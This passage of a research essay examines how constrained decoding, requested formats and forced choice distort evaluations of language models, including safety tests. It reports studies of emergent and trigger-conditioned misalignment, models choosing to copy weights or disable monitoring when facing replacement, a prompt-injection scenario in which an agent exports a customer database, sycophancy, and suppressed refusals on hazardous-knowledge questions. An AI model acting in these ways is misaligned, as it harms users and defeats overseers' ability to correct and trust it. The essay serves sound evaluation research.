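The second decoder can change only the 5% of outputs that were invalid, so it can't turn a text refusal into a call. This kind of mask is therefore unlikely to explain the large drops in refusals that researchers found when models could still answer in text. The third decoder blocks every text refusal, so forbidden calls rise to 83% even though the model's own probabilities haven't changed.

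All three runs would need the same rule for ending an answer, the same scoring, and several samples per request. The scoring should count attempted calls before any other software blocks them, and record faulty calls separately. The experiment should also include harmless requests, to test whether a decoder that reduces forbidden calls also blocks useful ones. Commercial APIs are less suitable because their settings can change the prompt as well as the mask, as Anthropic's do.

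Repeating the experiment with JSON and plain-text tool descriptions would show whether the input format changes the mask's effect. To find out when in training a model learned to treat text and tool calls differently, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model saved before and after its training on tool use.

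## How answer formats change measured values and alignment

Researchers also use fixed formats to find out what a model values, such as whether it puts honesty above privacy. They usually make the model choose from a short list. These questions have no correct answer to check against, so it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the format.

### Picking A or B

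*Incoherent Values?*, by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), is a recent example of the method. The prompt shows two statements, A and B, and the model must say which it prefers. The researchers ask about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and count how often each statement wins. Using both orders balances any habit of answering "A", though such a habit can still hide a real preference. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which makes repeated answers to the same prompt mostly identical, so the win rates are a poor measure of how strong a preference is.

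They then tested whether the choices were consistent. They wrote seven versions of each statement, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The standard is strict, since one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the result shows that a model can answer every forced choice without having consistent preferences.

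A common variant has the model write nothing. The researcher reads off the probabilities of the option letters as the next token and compares only those:

```
score for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))
```

This is the calculation a mask performs when it permits only `A` and `B`. The denominator is the feasible mass and, as with the one-token choices described earlier, the score also equals exact conditioning. Option-letter scoring therefore gives the result of an enforced format even though no decoder enforced anything. It also hides how much probability the model gave to other answers, as these invented figures show:

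| | P(A) | P(B) | Everything else | Score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 75% |
| Second model | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.992 | 75% |

The second model would almost never begin with either letter. It might write "My answer is B", or explain that it has no opinion, and the score would be the same.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's most probable answer letter differed from the answer it wrote. They asked six models 414 questions from US opinion surveys and shuffled the options ten times. The two answers differed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused part of the mismatch, as the smaller model declined to answer about half the questions. An earlier study by Santurkar and colleagues had left "Refused" out of the options it scored. On a separate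 knowledge test, the smaller model refused every question in the section on moral scenarios, but letter scoring still recorded an answer to each.

Letter scores can also reflect patterns in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question with the line "Answer: C", the larger Llama 2's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that letter scores were less accurate and less robust the more often they disagreed with the written answers.

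A simple safeguard is to record the denominator and discard the score when the denominator is too low. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) does this with AI judges that rate answers from 0 to 100 or mark them as refusals. It averages the valid ratings, weighted by their probabilities, but excludes any case in which the judge gave less than 25% of its probability to ratings and the refusal mark combined. This rule would keep the first model's score in the table above and reject the second's.

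### A political test without the forced choice

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) showed early on that forcing models to choose an answer affects results. People taking the Political Compass Test must respond to 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", and there is no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of these four answers.

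Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the same four options but left out the instruction to pick one. Four of the models, including both versions of GPT-4, never gave a valid answer, and a version of GPT-3.5 gave just one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave a valid answer to 75.8% of the propositions. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 argued for both sides. Only six were outright refusals.

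The researchers next tried four prompts that insisted on a valid answer. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label, while the most extreme added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 usually complied, but GPT-4 rarely did. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the prompt mentioned bad consequences.

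All of these formats were requested but not enforced with a mask. Nearly all of GPT-4's answers were invalid, so a mask could have changed almost every one, and it would still have produced a complete set of political opinions.

Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. Röttger and colleagues replaced "What is your opinion" with close paraphrases, and this alone moved Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 on the test's chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. For 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under some wordings and disagreed under others.

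In the last experiment, the models wrote free text, such as a blog post about the proposition, but the prompt still told them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

Röttger and colleagues report that the free-text answers were generally more right-wing and more libertarian. But every reversal went in the same direction, so the models may just be more likely to agree in multiple choice. A general tendency to agree would shift the political score in a direction that depends on how the propositions are worded.

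### Letting the model answer "it depends"

Researchers often compare the values a model endorses in the abstract, its stated preferences, with what it chooses in a concrete situation, its revealed preferences. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much this comparison depends on the permitted answers. (Cartagena and Teixeira's paper on tool-call safety has the same main title.)

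The study used 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. For stated preferences, 24 models compared the values in pairs. For revealed preferences, the models chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action. This gave two rankings of the values for each model. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

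The researchers first made the models choose, then also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". With these options, between 48.2% and 100% of a model's stated preferences were neutral. The rankings left out neutral answers, and the match changed as follows:

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
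| Neutral allowed | Forced | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

A model that must choose between two values it ranks equally will give a partly arbitrary answer. Allowing neutral answers removes many of these close comparisons from the stated ranking, which probably explains the rise to 0.7.

Many models answered nearly all the dilemmas neutrally, so their revealed rankings depended on the few remaining choices. The low correlations in the last row therefore don't show that models act against their stated values. Stated rankings can also have too little data. The 16 values form 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them leaves 12 comparisons. Connecting all 16 values in one ranking takes at least 15. The researchers excluded only models that were neutral more than 99% of the time.

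The answer format also affected whether more capable models appeared to act more consistently with their stated values. Among 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had a better match between stated and revealed preferences when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). There was no clear relationship in the other two setups.

### Short and long answers

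Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short choices with long answers to 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. In the short version, the model picked one of two actions, each linked to a set of values. From these choices the researchers estimated the model's preference for each of 301 values. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument, and the researchers scored each value by how early it appeared:

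```
preference for a value = −average(position of first argument using it / number of arguments)
```

If privacy first appears in the second of ten arguments, its position in that answer is 0.2. A value that tends to appear earlier gets a higher score.

The two sets of preferences were only weakly correlated in all five model families. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences improved the match modestly. The preferences in the long answers also changed with the number of arguments requested, and five-argument answers matched the longer ones least well.

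Part of the mismatch may come from the measurement, because choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. A model might open with a familiar argument for reasons unrelated to its preferences. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

*STONIC* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using ratings, choices between conflicting values, and free text. It reports the results from each format separately instead of averaging them. In *GYROval*'s summary, the median correlation between a model's questionnaire ratings and the values in its free text was 0.04, based on 14 cases.

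### Why researchers disagree about the direction

Forced choice changes results, but researchers disagree about whether it makes a model's values look stronger or weaker. *GYROval* collects the conflicting findings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for the order and labels of the options, and found that models' survey answers then looked close to random. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural leanings became stronger when models could answer freely. But *CDEval*, an earlier benchmark, checked six free-text answers from GPT-4 and found no leaning in five of them. Moore and colleagues found models' answers fairly consistent across multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

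Some of this disagreement could come from how each method treats neutral answers. Suppose that in free text a model favors tradition 10% of the time, favors change 5% of the time and gives a balanced answer the remaining 85%. Two kinds of forced choice could then give very different results:

| Method | Tradition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the balanced answers and rescale | 67% | 33% |
| Tell the model to choose, and it splits the balanced cases evenly | 52.5% | 47.5% |

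The first method makes the model look clearly traditional, and the second makes it look almost indifferent. A mask or option-letter score would act like the first method if the model gave the two options the same relative odds as in free text. The effect of instructing the model to choose is harder to predict.

*GYROval*'s experiment suggests that comparisons between models may be more reliable than absolute scores. It gave 20 models choices between two defensible actions. Changing the topic, role, language or temperature moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. Every question was a forced choice, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking would also hold for free-text answers.

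### The case for forced choice

Forced choice is practical because it gives every model the same options and produces answers that software can count, whereas a person or another model has to interpret free text. It can also reveal a leaning that is hard to see in a cautious answer. Röttger and colleagues read 100 invalid answers and found that the model argued for only one side in 22 of them, although in nearly all the answers it stated that it had no opinion to express.

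Mahajan and colleagues' results offer some support too. The preference ranking from Llama 3.1 405B's forced choices in the dilemmas correlated at about 0.7 with the ranking from the preferences it had stated when it was free to stay neutral. The two rankings would not have matched so well if its forced choices had been mostly arbitrary.

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, argue more directly that forced choice brings out an ordering already present in the model. They gave seven models two psychological questionnaires while assigning them random personas, and told them always to choose a specific letter. Each model's ranking of values with personas correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 with its ranking without them, so the rankings held up well when the persona changed. But the models had to choose a letter in both conditions, so the comparison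 doesn't show whether the format helped create the ranking.

The best evidence for enforced choices comes from tests in which models predict people's answers. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, generated 32 million answers from ten open-weight models and compared them with the answers of real survey participants in the US and Germany. One method enforced a JSON schema that permitted only the survey's options. Another let the model write freely and then had it classify its own answer. Averaged over the models and settings, the improvement in F1 over option-letter scoring was:

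| Survey | Enforced choice | Free text, then classified |
|---|---|---|
| US vote, 2016 | +0.148 | +0.127 |
| German vote, 2017 | +0.242 | +0.215 |
| German vote, 2025 | +0.218 | +0.184 |
| US social attitudes, 2021 | +0.015 | +0.037 |

On all three questions about voting, enforced choice did best, free text was close behind, and both did much better than option-letter scoring. Enforced choice and free text were also about equally consistent when the researchers reversed the options or replaced their names with letters.

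The enforced method included a written request for the format, so these figures combine the effects of the request and the enforcement. The task also differs from measuring a model's own values, because a participant's real vote gives a correct answer to check against, and people taking a survey usually choose from the same list. Ahnert and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to tests of a model's alignment.

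### Answer templates and emergent misalignment

An answer format can also determine whether a test detects harmful behavior. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior begins to behave badly in other areas. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

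In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that misaligned answers in the original experiments rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked a coding context. They then tested whether such prompts could expose misalignment that ordinary questions missed. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked eight open-ended questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" They asked these questions both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string.

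| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, no template | With the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A test using only ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong with these models. The template alone doesn't explain the harmful answers, because GPT-4o without the extra training gave none when asked to use it. The template seems to act as a cue for what the model learned from the training data. Telling the model that the user was a professional Python programmer, without asking for any format, also increased misaligned answers, though less than the code templates did.

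In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Hitler, such as his favorite composer. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer between a start marker and an end marker. After this training, the model behaved normally unless a prompt asked for the markers. When a prompt did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the general questions.

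The two papers on insecure code share several authors, so the second is not an independent replication. Domingues and colleagues cite separate work by Dickson (2025), which found that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend heavily on the response format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of the training prompts but kept their content, and the effect shrank by 52.5% on average. This result is about how a model learns the behavior, but it also suggests that models associate the behavior with the format they learned it in.

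Dubiński and colleagues only asked for the template, so their results show the effect of requesting a format. A mask that enforced the same template could add to the effect or reduce it, depending on which answers it blocked. The results also don't imply that JSON makes models misaligned in general. If the harmful training examples had been JSON tool calls, a request for JSON might trigger the misalignment, and a test in ordinary chat could miss it. Dubiński and colleagues describe a similar pattern in work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave models safety training after they had learned to cheat on tasks. Misalignment disappeared in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tasks.

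## What a format-constrained choice shows about the model

A log entry such as `{"action":"delete"}` is direct evidence that this system, with this prompt, schema and decoder, deletes the message. It may also be evidence that the model would delete the message if it were free to answer in any way, but that depends on how much of the model's probability went to answers outside the format, which the entry doesn't record.

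*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares two fixed replies to each prompt, both written by the researchers rather than the model. One agrees with the user's harmful or biased premise, and the other refuses or disagrees. A model counts as sycophantic if it gives the agreeing reply a higher average log probability per token. The paper treats this as a measure of the model's internal preferences, but, like an option-letter score, the comparison produces a clear winner even if the model would almost never write either reply.

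### Testing the system or the model

If an agent approves a doubtful expense claim, the money is paid even if the model would have asked a question had the format allowed it. This is the main reason to test a product exactly as it runs, with its own schema and tool settings. Ray treats the measured behavior as a property of the model, prompt, decoding algorithm, schema and validation software together. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends testing under conditions close to actual use, which it calls external validity.

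One reason to also measure the unconstrained model is that schemas change easily. A developer may add a tool, and other companies may use the same model with different schemas. Measuring the model without the schema also shows what to fix. If the expense agent's model asks for a clearer receipt when unconstrained, adding that option to the schema may be enough, but the option won't help if the model would approve the claim anyway.

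Comparisons between models can also depend on the format. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On 70 questions about sycophancy, GPT-5.2 resisted agreeing with the user in 57.1% of multiple-choice answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 42.1%. The order reversed in open-ended answers, where GPT-5.2 resisted in 60.0% and Opus in 75.0%. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. Even so, a buyer who saw only one format could pick the wrong model for a product that uses the other.

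### What one logged choice implies

Suppose an agent makes a choice in a single token, and its log shows one action with share q. If the feasible mass was Z, the model gave this action's label a probability of Zq before the mask, and the other 1 − Z went to text that the mask blocked. If a fraction r of that text would have expressed the same decision in other words, the decision's share without the mask is

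```
share = Zq + (1 − Z) × r
```

The log contains no information about r, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Therefore

```
Zq  ≤  share  ≤  Zq + 1 − Z
```

For the expense agent, Z was 0.2 and the logged share of approvals was 0.75, so the unconstrained share lies between 0.15 and 0.95. In the original example, all the blocked text consisted of requests for clarification, so r is 0 and the share is 0.15. If it had instead consisted of approvals such as "I would approve this claim", r would be 1 and the share would be 0.95, but the log would be the same.

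Statisticians face the same problem when some outcomes in a survey are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) attributes the basic result to Manski (1989), who showed that if we assume nothing about the missing outcomes, the range is as wide as the share of outcomes that are missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that no valid method can narrow such a range without further information or assumptions. Reading q as the model's own preference means assuming that r equals q, so that the blocked answers would split the same way as the permitted ones. This is hard to defend for an agent, because a model may leave the format precisely when none of the options fits.

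The range is narrow when the mask blocks little. If Z is 0.95 and q is 0.75, it runs from 0.71 to 0.76. Even a wide range can settle a practical question. For example, a decision keeps its majority without the mask whenever Zq is above 0.5, whatever the blocked text contained. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) applies the same point to incomplete evaluation logs.

The formula assumes that the decoder sampled its answers and that Z reflects the temperature it used. Under greedy decoding, the log contains only the most probable permitted action, so q is no longer a probability divided by Z. The range also applies only to the prompt that the agent received. If that prompt asked for JSON, the formula removes the effect of the mask but not the effect of the request.

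When Z varies between cases, an evaluator has to calculate the bounds for each case before averaging. Suppose that in half the cases Z is 1 and the agent never takes the action, and in the other half Z is 0.1 and the agent always takes it. The average share then lies between 0.05 and 0.50. Averaging Z and q first would give 0.275 to 0.725, which is wrong because the agent takes the action only in cases where the mask blocks most of the model's answers.

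The same arithmetic works for replies that software couldn't read. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) tested models that recommend housing. In one setup, 3.17% of replies were unreadable, and the measured outcome occurred in 39.0% of the rest. Treating all the unreadable replies as lacking that outcome, then as having it, gave a range of 37.8% to 41.0%, too narrow to affect the conclusion. Dropping the unreadable replies could have biased the comparison, because the same model's replies failed 4.74% of the time when the prompt gave no cue to the user's identity and 2.37% of the time with one of the names tested.

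### Reading the answers that the mask blocked

An evaluator can measure the unknown r with a free-form run. Suppose they run the expense agent's prompt without the mask and sort the 80% of answers that fall outside the schema. Of all answers, 70% ask for a clearer receipt, 6% approve the claim in other words, and 4% are too vague to classify. The share of approvals is then between 21% and 25%, before allowing for sampling error. The vague answers make this range four percentage points wide, compared with 80 before the free-form run.

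*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) narrowed its estimates of HIV prevalence in Malawi in a similar way, by sorting missing results according to why they were missing. This required assuming that one kind of missing result was unrelated to HIV status. An evaluator can assume less, because they can read the model's unconstrained answers.

Another model usually reads the answers, and its mistakes can undo the gain. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, studied models that sort items into two classes when nobody knows the true answers. They proved that if the errors can follow any pattern, the true share of items in each class could be anything from 0 to 1. Asking again or using several models doesn't help, because they may all make the same mistakes. Because outside information about the error rates does help, a person should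 label a random sample of the answers to measure how often the classifier errs in each direction.

Choices of several tokens need the feasible mass at every step. The agent that chose between `send_draft` and `ask_user` had Z_1 = 1, so applying the one-step formula to its first token would suggest that the unconstrained model sends the draft exactly 60% of the time. The mask changed the outcome at the second step, so the correct calculation uses the importance weight w, which is 0.05 for `send_draft` and 1 for `ask_user`:

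```
lower bound = average of w, counting outputs with other actions as 0
upper bound = lower bound + 1 − average of w
```

The lower bound is 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03. The average weight is 0.43, so the upper bound is 0.60. The gap of 0.57 is the probability that the model gave to `send_reminder`. Whether sending a reminder is the same decision as sending the draft depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A short log can give a poor estimate of the average weight, because it may contain none of the rare outputs with large weights.

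### False alarms and false reassurance

Suppose a safety test tells an agent that it is about to be replaced, and the schema permits only `copy_weights` and `disable_monitoring`. Without the mask, the model would object in words 98% of the time. With the mask, every run records a harmful action because the schema permits nothing else. Taking the two actions together, q is 1 and Z is 0.02. From those values alone, the unconstrained share of harmful decisions could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1. A report that the model "chose sabotage in 100% of runs" would be needlessly alarming about how the model behaves without the mask, but it would fairly warn of the risk in any product that uses that schema.

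The risk is greatest when a test offers no way to decline. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Choices Become Risks* that adding an explicit refusal option to harmful multiple-choice questions sharply reduced harmful answers from several highly capable models, often to near zero.

Listing options inflates some results more than others. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested whether models take risky actions to preserve themselves, first with two listed choices and then, on a sample of 50 cases, with none. The rates of risky action were similar for three of the four models in its published comparison, but GPT-5-Chat's rate was 91.2% with choices and 70.0% without. *Survive at All Costs* concludes that listing choices has little effect, but a 21-point gap is too large to be chance in a sample of 50. A judge model scored the open-ended answers, which may account for some of the gap.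 Even 70.0% is worrying, so in this case the format probably exaggerated a real problem.

The opposite error occurs when the mask blocks the unsafe action. Suppose a support agent can read customer records and close tickets, and a malicious message would make its model try to export the whole database in 30% of runs. The schema has no export action, which protects the system from this attack, but the model is still susceptible and the log shows no attempts. With q at zero and Z at 0.7, the unconstrained share could be as high as 0.30. If the developer later adds an export tool because the log shows no attempts, the attack may start to work. Software that rejects a bad call after the model has written it would leave a record of the attempt, whereas a mask leaves none unless someone logs the feasible mass.

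The reply schema blocked every tool call by the open-weight agents that Li and colleagues studied, so these agents would have scored perfectly on a test that counted forbidden calls.

A format can also make a test insensitive to whether a model refuses dangerous questions. WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, rewrote its questions in open-ended form and tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on both versions. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they refused in open-ended form as on those they didn't. The multiple-choice score therefore measures what a model knows, and would be much the same for a model that reliably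 refuses dangerous questions as for one with its safeguards removed.

The researchers took the most probable token from the whole vocabulary, without masking any tokens, so the model could have refused. They traced the lack of refusals to the instruction to answer with a letter. In Llama, activations on questions that it usually refused had a similarity to the refusal direction of about 0.11 when the questions were open-ended and 0.035 when they were multiple choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Some attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, favored answer letters. Switching off ten of these heads raised the probability of a refusal's first word from under 1% to about 5%. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but most of the suppression remained. The effects were weaker in Qwen.

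### A test that separates the causes

To support both claims, an evaluator can run each case in the three conditions described earlier (free-form, requested and enforced), turning on the mask without changing the prompt. Every prompt should list all the options, including declining.

These invented results show how often an agent declines, and what each pattern suggests:

| Free-form (%) | Requested (%) | Enforced (%) | Likely explanation |
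|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 79 | 78 | The format has little effect on declining |
| 80 | 30 | 29 | Asking for the format discourages declining |
| 80 | 79 | 25 | The mask blocks the way the model usually declines |

Runs that request a format and runs that enforce it need the same stop rule, because a mask that restricts the output to a list of names also ends the answer early. Every condition also needs a token limit high enough for the model to finish its answer. When Verma raised the limit on Qwen3-8B's answers to school mathematics problems from 8 tokens to 1,024, its accuracy rose from 0.08% to 93.18%. Evaluators should report how many answers reached the limit in each condition.

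The evaluator should also shuffle the options' order and names, and use each version in all three conditions. Otherwise an effect of order could be mistaken for an effect of the mask.

Each condition also needs repeated runs to measure chance variation, even at a temperature of zero. Verma changed only the software routine that computes attention, and the generated text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. For an action that a model takes about half the time, 100 independent runs per condition give a standard error of about 7 percentage points on the difference between conditions, and 400 runs give about 3.5. Rare actions need more runs, because a harmful action that never appears in 100 runs could still have a true rate of about 3%.

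Scoring should keep unreadable replies separate from refusals and harmful actions. Gringras scored results twice, once counting unreadable replies as unsafe and once leaving them out. For Gemini 3 Pro, adding a scaffold (software that makes the model work in steps) appeared to lower safety by 1.6 points under the first method and raise it by 0.6 points under the second. Worst-case bounds would show that such a small effect could be either positive or negative.

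### When the API hides the probabilities

Many evaluators can't see the model's probabilities, so they can't calculate Z from a log. They can estimate it by sending the requested prompt many times without enforcement and counting the outputs that the mask would have permitted. If 100 unenforced outputs are all valid, the mask probably affects no more than about 3% of outputs. This works only if turning on enforcement leaves the prompt unchanged, and Anthropic's structured outputs change it.

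Some APIs return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Suppose the list for the expense agent is `Could` at 0.55, `I` at 0.20 and `approve` at 0.15. The unlisted tokens share the remaining 0.10, so `reject` has a probability of at most 0.10, and Z is between 0.15 and 0.25. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) treats truncated lists the same way, keeping every full distribution that matches the returned probabilities and the unlisted total.

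An evaluator should also check whether the API calculates these figures before or after applying the mask. If the probabilities of the permitted tokens always sum to one, even for inputs that fit none of the options, the API probably calculates the figures after applying the mask, in which case they contain no information about Z.

### What evaluations report

Published results rarely include the settings needed for any of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the token limit. In 180 cases where both a model's developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the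 developers' contained none.

Output format and enforcement weren't among the basic settings, so the audit doesn't show how often reports mention them. But a record that omits the temperature is unlikely to include whether a mask was used. The original documents, including developers' system cards, may also have listed some settings that weren't entered in the database.

Research papers have similar gaps. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 papers that ran language models locally. Of those that released no code, only about 36% named the inference engine, so readers of the rest can't tell how the engine turned a schema into a mask. Verma's example run record includes the engine, decoding settings and scoring rules, but has no entry for a schema or mask.

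Even evaluators who report "structured output" may not know what their software did. According to *ClaimDB* (2026), some agent frameworks imitate it by telling the model to give its final answer through a particular tool, even where real enforcement is available. This makes comparisons between models uneven. On a task with three labels, a model under enforcement always produces a valid label, so it would get about a third right by guessing. Without enforcement, a model can lose marks for correct answers in the wrong format.

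In early 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on draft guidance for automated benchmarks, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The international network's guidance covers how evaluators format prompts, query models and score outputs, but leaves out tests of agents and of how models tend to behave, where a blocked option matters most. Gringras found no major standard that requires both multiple-choice and open-ended results, and recommends stating the response format with every safety score.

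*Claw-Eval* (2026) shows that better reporting is practical. This agent benchmark runs every model through the same published code and reports how often its tool schema rejected a call (3.3% of the time across 14 models). Other evaluations could report the essentials in a few lines: the exact schema and tool-choice setting, whether the software requested or enforced them, the engine and its version, how the model could decline, and how many replies were unreadable or unfinished. Evaluators with access to the probabilities could add the feasible mass for each decision.
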